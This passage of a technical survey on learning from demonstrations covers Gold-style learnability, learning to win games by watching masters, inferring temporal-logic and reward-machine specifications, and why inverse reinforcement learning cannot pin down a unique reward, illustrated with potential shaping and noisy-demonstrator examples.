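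A learner may also see the intermediate steps, as a student does when a teacher solves an equation on a blackboard. For a Turing machine, these are the symbol it reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along the tape. Its internal state remains hidden. Because the unlimited memory is on the tape, where the learner can see it, the learner only has to infer the machine's finite control. This is a finite-state transducer, a machine with finitely many internal states that produces one output symbol for each input symbol. Every candidate transducer produces an output at each step, so the learner can go through a list of them and discard each one that disagrees with the record. This method requires the learner to know what kind of machine it is watching.

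Even with all these steps visible, a teacher has no general method for working out how much to demonstrate. A characteristic set is a finite set of inputs from which the learner gets the target right, whatever further examples come with it. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* proves that no learner has characteristic sets whose total length stays within a computable bound, even for machines that run quickly. The proof uses pairs of machines that both run a program T for as many steps as their input has symbols. The two machines behave identically unless T has stopped by then, in which case one outputs 1 and the other 0.

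If T ever stops, the two machines compute different functions, and at least one of their characteristic sets must contain an input long enough to reveal the difference. If we had a computable bound on the length of such inputs, we could test both machines on every input up to that bound. Their outputs would differ on one of these inputs exactly when T stops, so the test would solve the halting problem. It remains open whether a few examples could be enough if they can be very long.

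The choice of demonstrator can make learning much easier. One fast method builds a transducer by repeatedly merging the states that look most alike in the record. It fails on some targets, but for every total computable function, some Turing machine's visible steps let the method learn the function from a polynomial number of examples.

### Games that never end

In all these problems the learner tries to reproduce the expert's policy. A learner could instead try to achieve what the expert achieves, perhaps by other means. *Learning to Win Process-Control Games Watching Game-Masters* (Case, Ott and colleagues, 1998) studies learners that know the game and watch others win it, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the learner does not know the goal.

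The player of a process-control game wins by keeping the process out of bad states forever, and loses as soon as it reaches one. Ott and Stephan, in *Structural Measures for Games and Process Control in the Branch Learning Model*, give the example of a controller that must always keep a room between two temperatures. Kummer and Ott (1996), in *Learning Branches and Learning to Win Closed Games*, proved that learning to win such games is equivalent to finding endless paths through trees. Each node in the tree is a finite sequence of moves after which the player has not yet lost, and a winning strategy is a computable endless path.

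A learner might have a program for the game or only observe which sequences of moves lose. Kummer and Ott show that computing a strategy directly from the program and learning one from observation are incomparable, since each sometimes works when the other fails. Suppose that exactly one move is safe at every turn. With the program, a player can test moves until it finds the safe one. A learner that only observes the game would have to settle on a program for the sequence of safe moves. That sequence could be any computable function, so by Gold's theorem no learner succeeds on all such games.

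Observation can do better in games based on counting the lines a program prints. The program runs for one step per turn and prints at most one line per step. The player opens with a number k, then plays 0 as long as the program has printed at most k lines. If the program prints line k + 1, the player must from then on name the steps at which it prints its next lines, naming one each turn. Any wrong move loses.

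If the program prints only seven lines, any opening of 7 or more wins. An opening of 5 loses because the program never prints an eighth line, so after the sixth line the player can name the step of the seventh but not of the eighth. If the program prints forever, every opening wins, because the player can run the program ahead and read off the steps.

When the program is sure to stop printing, an observer can guess the smallest opening after which playing 0 has not yet lost, and this guess eventually settles on a winning one. But no algorithm can compute a winning strategy from the program in a single attempt. If one could, we could write a program that finds the opening k chosen for its own game, prints k + 1 lines, and stops.

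Learning a strategy eventually isn't much use to a player who must act at once and can't take back a move. Ott and Stephan describe games in which at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" wins. An observer can guess "always 0" until it sees that strategy lose, then switch to "always 1". A player has to choose its first move before it knows whether either strategy loses, and may already have lost by the time it finds out.

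### Learning from masters

A master is an agent who plays a winning strategy. Case and colleagues show that a learner given a complete program for a game may still be unable to find a winning strategy, even if it can revise its answer finitely many times, and that watching masters can enable it to find one.

The line-counting game, a variation on a construction in one of Ott and Stephan's proofs, illustrates both points. Suppose the game now allows programs that print for ever as well as programs that stop printing, and some algorithm could settle on a winning strategy for each of them. If the strategy for a program opens with k, the program prints for ever exactly if it prints more than k lines. We could then guess whether any program prints for ever and change the guess only finitely many times, but the earlier proof about printing programs showed that this is impossible.

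A learner who watches a master's opening move gets the missing fact about the program, which the learner could not have worked out from the program itself. The master wins, so the opening is safe, and the learner can settle at once on the strategy "open with the same number, then follow the rules".

The learner can win without being able to describe how the master plays. Suppose the player also switches a lamp on or off at each turn, with no effect on the game. A learner that watches any master can copy the opening and leave the lamp off. To learn the master's own strategy, it would also have to learn the lamp's pattern, which could be any computable sequence of zeros and ones. By Gold's theorem, no learner can do this for every master. A learner that tries to copy everything therefore fails at a task that is easy for one that knows which differences don't matter.

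In the lamp game, the learner can win whichever winning strategy the master uses, which learning theorists call learning from arbitrary masters. With selected masters, the learner only has to succeed when it watches a master chosen for being helpful. Case and colleagues prove that selected masters are strictly more helpful than arbitrary ones. They also prove that, even with selected masters, learning to win can be possible when learning the master's own strategy is not. The lamp game isn't an example of this second result, because one could select a master who leaves the lamp off.

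A selected master could help the learner by flashing the lamp p times at the start, where p is the number of a program for a winning strategy, and then leaving it off. The learner would only need to count the flashes. This is more like passing on a written answer than demonstrating a skill. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* excludes a similar trick by requiring its learners to succeed on examples in any order, because a chosen order could encode the answer. Results about selected masters therefore apply to cooperative teachers and may not apply to an expert who is just doing a job.

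Watching more masters also helps. Case and colleagues prove that for every m, some games can be learned by watching m + 1 masters but not by watching m, whether the masters are arbitrary or selected. For example, a second master can reveal that the learner has a choice, because if two masters act differently after the same history, both actions must be compatible with winning.

### Settling with a master's help

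Because a game can have many winning strategies, Kummer and Ott distinguish two kinds of BC learning. In the strict kind, all hypotheses from some point on describe the same winning strategy. In the weak kind, each hypothesis from some point on describes a winning strategy, but not necessarily the same one, so the learner may make infinitely many semantic mind changes. For the courier, this would mean an account that describes different but acceptable behaviour every day.

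A learner can learn the line-counting game in the weak sense from the program alone. Each day it runs the program a little longer and recommends opening with the number of lines printed so far. If the printing stops, the recommendation settles on a winning opening. If it never stops, every recommendation wins, but the number keeps rising. Strict BC learning is impossible because it requires the opening to settle, which the argument above rules out.

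Ott and Stephan compared these kinds of learning by how strong an oracle an algorithm needs to match them if it must compute a strategy from the program in a single attempt. It needs an oracle for the halting problem to match every strict BC learner, and an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have that oracle to match every weak one. The second oracle would be enough to win every game that has a computable winning strategy.

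A master can have a similar effect. In Case and colleagues' final theorem, the presence of a selected master reduces infinitely many semantic mind changes to finitely many syntactic ones. The learner settles on a single program for one winning strategy instead of switching forever between different strategies. In the line-counting game, any master works, and the learner can write its final program after seeing one move.

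## Goals written as patterns, formulas or automata

Even if a learner settles on one program, an inspector may be unable to tell what it does, because no general method can determine this for arbitrary programs. Three weaker languages for goals avoid this problem. A regular expression describes a pattern in a string of events. A temporal-logic formula states a condition on the order of events. A finite automaton processes events one at a time, and its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in.

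In all three languages, an algorithm can decide whether two hypotheses describe the same set of strings. A behaviourally correct learner can therefore compare each new hypothesis with its earlier ones and repeat the earliest equivalent one. Once all its new hypotheses are correct, it settles on a single one, so computation is no obstacle to settling. Positive examples may still not be enough to determine the goal, and a small change in the language can affect whether they are.

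### Loops that must run and loops that may be skipped

Suppose a courier's log for one day is a string in which a stands for a delivery and b for a collection, so aab means two deliveries and then a collection. Angluin's 1980 paper considers patterns built from letters in only two ways, by putting one pattern after another and by putting a pattern inside a loop, with no "or" operator. Lange and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, every loop runs at least once, so a⁺b⁺ means one or more deliveries followed by one or more collections. In the second, a loop may also run zero times, so a∗b∗ also allows a day with only collections, or an empty day.

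The first version is learnable from positive examples. Every letter in the pattern adds at least one letter to every string it produces, so a pattern that fits ab can have at most two letters. Only eight different sets of strings are then possible, and two more examples can reduce them to one:

| Logs so far | Patterns that still fit | Learner's guess |
|---|---|---|
| ab | ab, a⁺b, ab⁺, a⁺b⁺, (ab)⁺, (a⁺b)⁺, (ab⁺)⁺, (a⁺b⁺)⁺ | ab |
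| ab, abab | (ab)⁺, (a⁺b)⁺, (ab⁺)⁺, (a⁺b⁺)⁺ | (ab)⁺ |
| ab, abab, aabb | (a⁺b⁺)⁺ | (a⁺b⁺)⁺ |

The learner always guesses the intersection of the sets that still fit. Any string belongs to only finitely many of these sets, a property called finite thickness. Lange and colleagues point out that an algorithm can also compute the list of candidates from the first string. The learner can therefore store the list and discard the strings, and it changes its guess only when a new string is not in the guessed set.

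In the second version, the same three logs fit a∗b∗a∗b∗, which allows at most two rounds. A round is a run of deliveries followed by a run of collections, and either run may be missing. The logs also fit the pattern for every higher limit, as well as (a∗b∗)∗, which allows any string of a's and b's. The log ababab has three rounds, so it would rule out a limit of two but not a limit of three. However many days the record covers, some limit fits all of its logs.

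The pattern with no limit therefore has no tell-tale, as Angluin proved, so no learner can succeed on this class, even one that is allowed to keep changing its hypothesis forever.

If loops must run at least once, a four-letter string rules out every pattern with more than four letters, but if loops may be skipped, even a pattern with a thousand letters can match the string "ab", because all its other letters may be in loops that were skipped.

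Loops that may be skipped cause no such trouble when there is only one letter, because strings then differ only in length and the order of the loops doesn't matter. Suppose the courier always makes two deliveries and may add any number of batches of three and of five. The lengths 2, 5 and 7 form a tell-tale. The learner takes the shortest length, 2, as the fixed part, then explains 5 by a loop of length 3 and 7 by a loop of length 5. Together these loops produce every extra length except 1, 2, 4 and 7, so few further loops could add anything. With two letters, each extra round produces strings that fewer rounds could not.

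### Temporal logic and the size of a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for requirements on the order of events. The version for finite strings, LTLf, combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time. If a stands for a delivery and b for a collection, F b means a collection happens at some point, G a means every event is a delivery, a U b means deliveries continue until a collection, and X b means the next event is a collection.

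LTLf formulas fall under Gold's theorem if their length is unlimited. The formula a ∧ X(b ∧ ¬X true) holds only for the string ab, since ¬X true means there is no next event. Every other string has a similar formula, and formulas joined with "or" can describe any finite set. The formula "true" permits every string, which gives the infinite set that Gold's theorem requires. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, acknowledge that Gold's result covers both LTLf formulas and finite automata.

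Preferring short formulas makes things worse if it is the only rule. The shortest formula that fits any set of positive examples is "true", which permits every string, as the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) explains. Choosing the formula that permits the fewest strings instead gives a list of the examples. Roy and colleagues combine the two rules by setting a maximum size n and looking for a formula within it that permits as few strings as possible. They take this approach from Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko, who proposed it for automata in 2018.

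Their theorems guarantee that, for any fixed set of examples, the algorithm stops with a formula such that no other formula of size at most n fits the examples and permits strictly less. The theorems do not cover what happens as examples accumulate. But with a fixed alphabet, only finitely many formulas have size at most n, and any finite class is learnable from positive examples. If the courier's rule is in the class, the strictest formula that fits the log is eventually equivalent to it. The learner settles on one formula if it keeps its old formula whenever the new one is equivalent.

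This depends on the courier's rule fitting within the bound. An automaton's size is its number of states, and a limit of j rounds needs 2j + 1 states, with two for each round and one for strings that have gone over the limit. A bound of ten states therefore allows a limit of four rounds, but not five. If the limit is five, a complete record leaves only the automaton that permits everything, so the learner ends up with no rule. This is because an automaton with at most ten states that rejects anything must reject some string of at most nine letters, and every string that short fits into five rounds.

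As with the limit on the number of acceptable sites, demonstrations can't show that the bound is too low. If the bound kept rising as the record grew, Gold's theorem would apply again.

### Searching for the strictest formula

Roy and colleagues' algorithm for automata starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every string. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to find an automaton within the bound that accepts all the examples but only some of the strings the current one accepts. It repeats this with each automaton it finds until there is no stricter one. The search is possible because if one n-state automaton is strictly more permissive than another, the two must differ on some string of at most n² letters, a limit that doesn't exist for arbitrary programs.

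In tests on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 positive strings from each, the method needed about a seventh as many steps as Avellaneda and Petrenko's, although the running times were similar.

Formulas are harder. For LTLf formulas of size 10, the theoretical limit on the length of a distinguishing string is 2²⁰⁴⁸. Roy and colleagues capped the length at 8 in their faster method, which gives up the guarantee of finding a strictest formula. They generated 10,000 positive strings of length 10 from each of 12 common formulas and allowed 1,000 seconds for each search. The faster method found a formula at least as strict as the original in five of the 12 cases. A slower method, which keeps the guarantee if it has time to finish, did so in three. In the other cases, any formula found permitted something the original forbids.

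The size limit of 10 subformulas may be part of the reason, since two of the original formulas, as written, have 17 and 19. An experiment with simulated drone flights produced readable rules, such as "the drone either always glides or never glides", but there was no known true rule to compare them with.

Real logs can also contain errors. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each observed trace (the recorded sequence of events) with a group of similar traces, then look for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace in each group. They report formulas closer to the correct ones than earlier methods find. However, if all the traces were positive examples, the smallest formula would again be "true".

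Labels can show when learning has finished. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner keeps a list of formulas, which can run to millions, and asks a person to label an execution on which two of them disagree. Each answer eliminates every formula that conflicts with it. If the list contains the intended rule and no two remaining formulas disagree on any possible execution, the learner can stop and announce its answer, which is called finite learning.

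### Rules that random behaviour would seldom satisfy

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoid "true" with a probability model. Their goal is a reward of 1 for a whole trace that satisfies a rule and 0 for any other. They score a rule by comparing how often the demonstrator satisfies it with how often random actions would. If q is the share of N demonstrations that satisfy the rule and p is the probability that random actions do, its weight is roughly

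exp(N · [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]),

or zero if q is less than p.

Random actions always satisfy "true", so its weight is 1. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule, its weight simplifies to p⁻⁵. This is 32 for a rule that random actions satisfy half the time, and 100,000 for one they satisfy a tenth of the time. A rule remains possible even if a demonstration breaks it. If only four of the five satisfy the rule with p = 1/10, its weight is still about 900.

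In the experiment, a robot in a grid world already knew it had to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that after touching water, it must also visit a drying tile before recharging. The program searched 930 candidate formulas from a small grammar and recovered exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. It had to compute p for only 172 of them, because when two nested rules fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one always scores at least as well. This was a single task with the right rule among the candidates, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

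The model therefore also favours the strictest rule, at least among nested rules that fit equally well. A rule that permitted only the five demonstrated traces would usually score even higher, but the grammar could not express it. The limited list of candidates thus keeps the learner from choosing such a rule, which is also the purpose of Roy and colleagues' size bound.

The theorems concern finding the most probable rule for a given set of demonstrations. They don't show that the answer eventually stops changing as demonstrations are added. It will stop changing if the demonstrations are independent draws from the assumed model, the demonstrator does better than chance, and the list of candidate rules is finite and contains the true rule. The true rule then has the highest expected score, so with probability 1 the learner eventually settles on it permanently. A courier who always obeys the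 rule in the same habitual way violates the assumption that demonstrations are independent draws from the model. If the list includes a rule describing the habit, the learner may choose that rule instead.

Later work made larger searches possible. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) introduced a search for probable rules among finite automata, which are too numerous to check one by one. The evidence that this search is efficient is experimental.

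*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) represents a robot's task as an automaton and defines a version with a probability on each transition. In that version, an automaton that permits every string must give some probability to strings that never occur, which leaves less for those that do. Frequencies can therefore supply some of the negative evidence that a text in Gold's sense lacks.

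### Machines that pay out reward

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step. Its states, called nodes, record how far a task has progressed. In a standard example, a robot must visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order, and the current node records which room comes next. An observer can see where the robot is and what it does, but not the node or the reward.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) recovers such machines from behaviour. The data give the probability of each action in each position after each sequence of rooms, up to some maximum length. If the robot acts differently in the same cell of room B after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the machine. For example, a robot that has already visited A heads for C, while one that hasn't heads for A.

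These differences serve as negative examples. A SAT solver looks for a one-node machine consistent with all of them, then a two-node machine, and so on. A one-node machine ignores history, so it fails if any two histories lead to different behaviour in the same place. Choosing the smallest machine is therefore sensible here, although choosing the smallest formula was useless with positive examples alone. Once the program has the nodes, it uses an ordinary IRL method to find reward values that explain the actions, and many sets of values may fit.

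Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| · u² are enough to find a machine that gives the same behaviour as the true one after histories of any length in that environment. Here |S| is the number of positions and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. For the four rooms, with 16 positions and 4 nodes, the formula gives 256, but histories of length 6 were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which were the true one with its nodes renamed in every possible way.

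The learner can calculate the required length in advance and stop there, so this too is finite learning. Without the bound u, it could keep the smallest machine until some history contradicted it. It would eventually settle, but it could not tell when it had. Both conclusions assume exact action probabilities. Real demonstrations only provide estimates, and Shehab and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors to future work. They also assume that the demonstrator acts with some randomness, so that every feasible history eventually occurs.

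Even with perfect data, the smallest machine may not be the true one. In another of their examples, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through arrangement d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. An observer therefore can't tell the success node from the failure node by watching what the robot does next.

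More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes, the true number, fitted the behaviour. When limited to three nodes, the solver still found a machine that fitted. Three nodes are enough because success and failure can end at the same node and differ only in the rewards on the arrows leading into it. Without those rewards, the nodes and arrows would show the same ending for both.

Two papers work with less information. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop the assumption that the observer knows which features of a position matter, such as which cells belong to which room. They work out what data are enough then, and let the learner ask for continuations of particular trajectories. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies machines learned from unreliable observations. It warns that an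 agent may collect only successful traces along one route, which lack the incomplete attempts and dead ends needed to learn the intermediate nodes and the alternative routes.

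## One environment, many rewards

In the block-stacking example, more than 1,000 reward machines fitted perfect data. Ordinary reward functions, which depend only on the latest step, have the same problem. A demonstrator's behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify a single reward, however long the record.

The extreme case is the zero reward, which fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the value of the observed policy from state s. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no other action leads to next states with a higher average V than the policy's action does. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof, which is that the current state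 gives the same reward whatever the agent does there, so actions can differ only in the value of the next states they lead to.

For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of rewards, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities. These still hold if we add two compatible rewards or multiply one by a positive number, so if any nonzero reward fits, infinitely many do.

### Potential shaping

Some of the alternative rewards look like sensible goals. Suppose an agent at the start can enter G, which ends the task and gives a reward of 1, or L, a room whose only exit leads back to the start. Entering or leaving L gives no reward, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Going straight to G is worth 1. Visiting L first delays the reward by two steps, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and going in and out of L forever is worth 0. The best policy is to enter G immediately.

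Now give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. On each step the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. With Φ(L) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
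| start to G | 1 | 1 |
| start to L | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| L to start | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The agent leaves L one step after entering it, so the loss of 5 is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the start and cancels the gain. A visit to L followed by G is still worth 0.81, and going straight to G is still worth 1. The returns from the start and the best policy are therefore unchanged. But anyone who read the shaped reward would conclude that the agent values L, although it has no interest in L. With Φ(L) = −5 the signs reverse, and the agent seems to dislike L. Since Φ(L) can be any number, the reward for entering L is no evidence of what the agent wants. The account that gave the courier five points for entering the old town and deducted five for leaving it used the same device without discounting.

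Because the cancellation works along any path, shaping lowers the return of every infinite trajectory from a state s by exactly Φ(s), as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This reduction depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't affect the comparison between two policies.

The potential has to be zero wherever the task ends, because the agent never leaves such a state and so the potential added on entry is never subtracted. If Φ(G) were −2, entering G would give a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent would do better to go in and out of L for ever. For the same reason, adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only in a task that never ends. If every step here gave 1 more, entering G would give 2, but going round for ever would give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

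Shaping can also make the zero reward hard to recognise. For any potential Φ, the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) makes every policy optimal, although it may assign a different number to every step. Someone could read a table of these numbers without noticing that all policies are equally good under it.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), they showed that it is the only addition to a reward that preserves the optimal policies under every transition rule. When the environment is fixed and known, other changes can preserve them too. For instance, the reward at G could be changed to 2, and the agent would still enter G at once.

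### When the ambiguity matters

Whether it matters that several rewards fit depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and colleagues express this with two ways of sorting rewards into groups. Let f(R) be the complete data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce. Two rewards belong to the same data group if f gives the same result for both, and then no amount of data can separate them. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as a best policy. Two rewards belong to the same use group if g gives the same result for both, and then it doesn't matter which of them the learner finds. The data are enough for the use if every data group lies inside a single use group:

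whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), also g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the example, the original and the shaped reward belong to the same data group. If the purpose is to reach G as the demonstrator does, they also belong to the same use group, and the ambiguity is harmless. If the purpose is to learn what the demonstrator gains by entering L, one reward gives 0 and the other 4.5, and the data are not enough to decide between them. Better processing would not help, because anything computed from the data is the same for both rewards.

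In Gold's theory the two groupings coincide, because any program for the target set is a correct answer. For inferred rewards, whether they coincide depends on which of the three meanings of "correct" one uses. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explicitly looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, instead of trying to recover a player's exact reward.

### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

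The size of the data groups depends on how the demonstrator chooses. Take first an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action at least sometimes, so that ties show up in the record. Skalse and colleagues give a recipe for all the rewards that fit:

1. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, with 0 for states that end the task. These numbers will be the values of the states.
2. Give each optimal action the reward Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], where E is the average over next states.
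3. Give every other action any smaller reward than this formula would.

With Ψ(start) = −3 and Ψ(L) = 0, the reward is −3 for entering G and 2.7 for leaving L, and it can be anything below −3 for entering L, such as −4. An agent with this reward loses by entering G, but it would lose more by going round for ever, so it enters G at once. A record of optimal behaviour therefore doesn't show whether reaching G is rewarding or only less bad than the alternative.

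A record of an optimal agent's journeys contains even less information than its full policy, because the agent never enters L and so never shows what it would do there. The record therefore only loosely constrains the reward for leaving L. If the other two rewards are 1 and 0, the reward for leaving L must be less than about 0.21, since otherwise a detour through L would be worth more than 1.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where the advantage A(s, a) is 0 for a best action and otherwise minus the value the agent loses by taking it. β sets how strongly losses deter the agent. Entering L loses 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so with β = 10 the agent enters G with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁹), about 87.0 per cent. If the reward at G were 2, the loss would double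 and the probability would rise to 97.8 per cent. An optimal agent would behave the same way in both cases.

The mistakes are informative only because their frequency depends on how bad they are. A courier who takes a random exit on one day in ten, however bad that exit is, reveals no more about the reward than an optimal courier.

A maximum-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices, measured by their entropy. Unlike the Boltzmann-rational agent, it accounts for its own future randomness when it values an action. With the original reward and β = 10, it enters G about 85.5 per cent of the time. An observer who mistakes one kind of agent for the other will infer slightly wrong numbers even from a perfect record, and real demonstrators may fit neither model.

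Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of noisy agent leave the same ambiguity when β is known. One part of it is potential shaping. The other arises when the reward depends on the state a step leads to, because behaviour depends only on the average reward over the possible next states. For example, if a bridge is open half the time, a reward of 10 for finding it open and −10 for finding it closed leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0 either way. This second part disappears if the reward has the form R(s, a), which does not depend on the next state.

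Economists found the shaping result earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on models in which people make choices with random shocks to their preferences. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, these models and maximum-entropy IRL predict the same behaviour.

Counting unknowns explains the size of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that with n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they give only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In the city with ten junctions and two exits from each, the reward has 20 numbers and the behaviour fixes 10. The other 10 are the potentials, one per junction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends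 the result to environments with infinitely many states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on steps that have probability zero.

The zero reward no longer explains every behaviour of such agents. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) object to the common argument that constant rewards prove IRL is always hopeless, because a constant reward implies specific behaviour under the maximum-entropy model. In the example, an agent with the zero reward would care only about the bonus for randomness, so it would enter L more often than G to keep the task going.

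But Kim and colleagues also describe a case in which noise does not help. Every exit from every junction leads to a junction chosen at random, and the agent gains 10 extra points whenever it is at one particular junction. Its choices do not affect how often it gets there, so it chooses its exits evenly. It would do the same with a constant reward, so its behaviour does not reveal that it values that junction.

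The results for noisy agents also require the observer to know β. If the rewards double and β halves, every probability stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) therefore sets the noise level to 1 by convention and measures rewards in the resulting units. So even if the courier is noisy, the observer can't tell from the routes whether the reward is −1 or −2 points per minute without separate information about how careful the courier is.

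### What each kind of record is enough for

The table compares four uses of an inferred reward. It assumes unlimited data, a correct model of the demonstrator and, for noisy demonstrators, a known β.

| Use | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Find a best policy in the same environment | enough | enough |
| Find a best policy after an exit closes | not in general | enough |
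| Find a best policy after an exit leads somewhere else | not in general | not in general |
| Tell whether the demonstrator prizes L | not enough | not enough |

Noisy behaviour is more informative than optimal behaviour in the second row's case, where some actions become unavailable and the rest work as before. Suppose a courier can take the hill road, the river road or the ring road, and the hill road is best. An optimal courier always takes the hill road, so we can't tell from the record which of the other two is better. A noisy courier sometimes takes each of them, and takes the better one more often. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all rewards compatible with a noisy agent's behaviour give the same prediction in this case.

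Their guarantee fails if the effects of the actions change. If the shaped reward from the example is written as R(s, a), choosing the door to L gives a reward of 4.5 wherever the door leads. If the door then jams, an agent that tries it stays at the start. An agent with the original reward still goes to G, but one with the shaped reward collects 4.5 at every attempt and never loses 5 for leaving L, so it keeps trying the jammed door for ever.

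The form R(s, a, s′) avoids this particular failure, because the shaping formula gives 0 for a step from the start to the start. But the original demonstrations contain no such step, so any other reward for it would fit them equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any table of average rewards for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward matches the true one in the old environment and gives exactly that table in the new one. Finding a reward that is correct in every environment, not just the observed one, therefore takes further assumptions or data from several environments.

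### Settling on one reward by convention

In the ten-junction city, the learner could settle permanently on a reward that copied the courier's behaviour. A short argument, not taken from these papers, shows that a learner can still do this when several actions are equally good. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the learner reads a text of all the pairs (s, a) in which action a is optimal in state s. After each example, the learner outputs the reward that assigns 0 to every pair seen so far and −1 to every other pair.

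There are only finitely many pairs, so the last optimal one eventually appears, and the reward never changes after that. From then on, a policy that uses only the demonstrator's optimal actions earns 0, the most any policy can earn. A policy that might take some other action in a state earns less than 0 on average from that state. The learned reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's reward. In the recipe above, this reward is the choice Ψ = 0 with −1 for all non-optimal actions.

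The learner thus succeeds in the explanatory sense. It is also confident, because its list of pairs must stop growing on any text. It is not a finite learner, because it can't tell whether some state has another, equally good action that has yet to appear. But it has not found the demonstrator's reward. In the example, it settles on 0 for entering G, −1 for entering L and 0 for leaving L, while the demonstrator's values are 1, 0 and 0.

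A different convention would lead to a different final answer. A rule like Ng and Russell's makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives 1 for entering G and −1 for entering or leaving L, which suggests that the agent strongly dislikes L. Two learners with different conventions can therefore settle permanently on different goals, even though they read the same endless record and agree about every action.

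Rewards were attractive partly because they can be brief. Rawat and Rust quote Ng and Russell's view that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does. The reward of 0 and −1 lacks this advantage because it lists the policy action by action.

Van der Laan and colleagues point out an equally simple choice for noisy demonstrators. If β = 1, the logarithm of each action's probability is itself a compatible reward. It reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, and it also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

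Economists more often use an anchor, which means that they fix the reward of one action in each state in advance, usually at 0. Kang gives the method, and it works neatly in the example. Suppose an observer knows that a maximum-entropy agent with β = 10 enters G 85.5 per cent of the time and L 14.5 per cent, and assumes that entering and leaving L pay 0. For an anchor action with reward 0 and probability p, the value of a state is γ times the average value of the next state, minus ln(p)/β. L has only one exit, which the agent takes with probability 1, so

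V(L) = 0.9 V(start) and V(start) = 0.9 V(L) − ln(0.145)/10 ≈ 0.81 V(start) + 0.193.

This gives V(start) ≈ 1.016. The reward for entering G is V(start) + ln(0.855)/10, which comes to 1, as it should.

If the agent actually gained 4.5 by entering L and lost 5 by leaving it, it would behave exactly the same way. The calculation would again return 1, 0 and 0, but two of the three numbers would now be wrong. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction because, for any noisy behaviour of this kind, some reward that satisfies the anchor can explain it. The behaviour can therefore never refute the anchor. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is the decision to replace one, and the model takes its cost as given. If that cost is right, the anchor adds information from outside the demonstrations.

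Adversarial IRL, a more elaborate training method, has the same problem. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, using a score made up of a reward and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that even after ideal training, the total score is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. An observer could get the same information by counting how often the expert takes each action. Extracting the reward from the score requires further assumptions, including that the outcomes of actions are deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state.

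### Estimates that never stop changing

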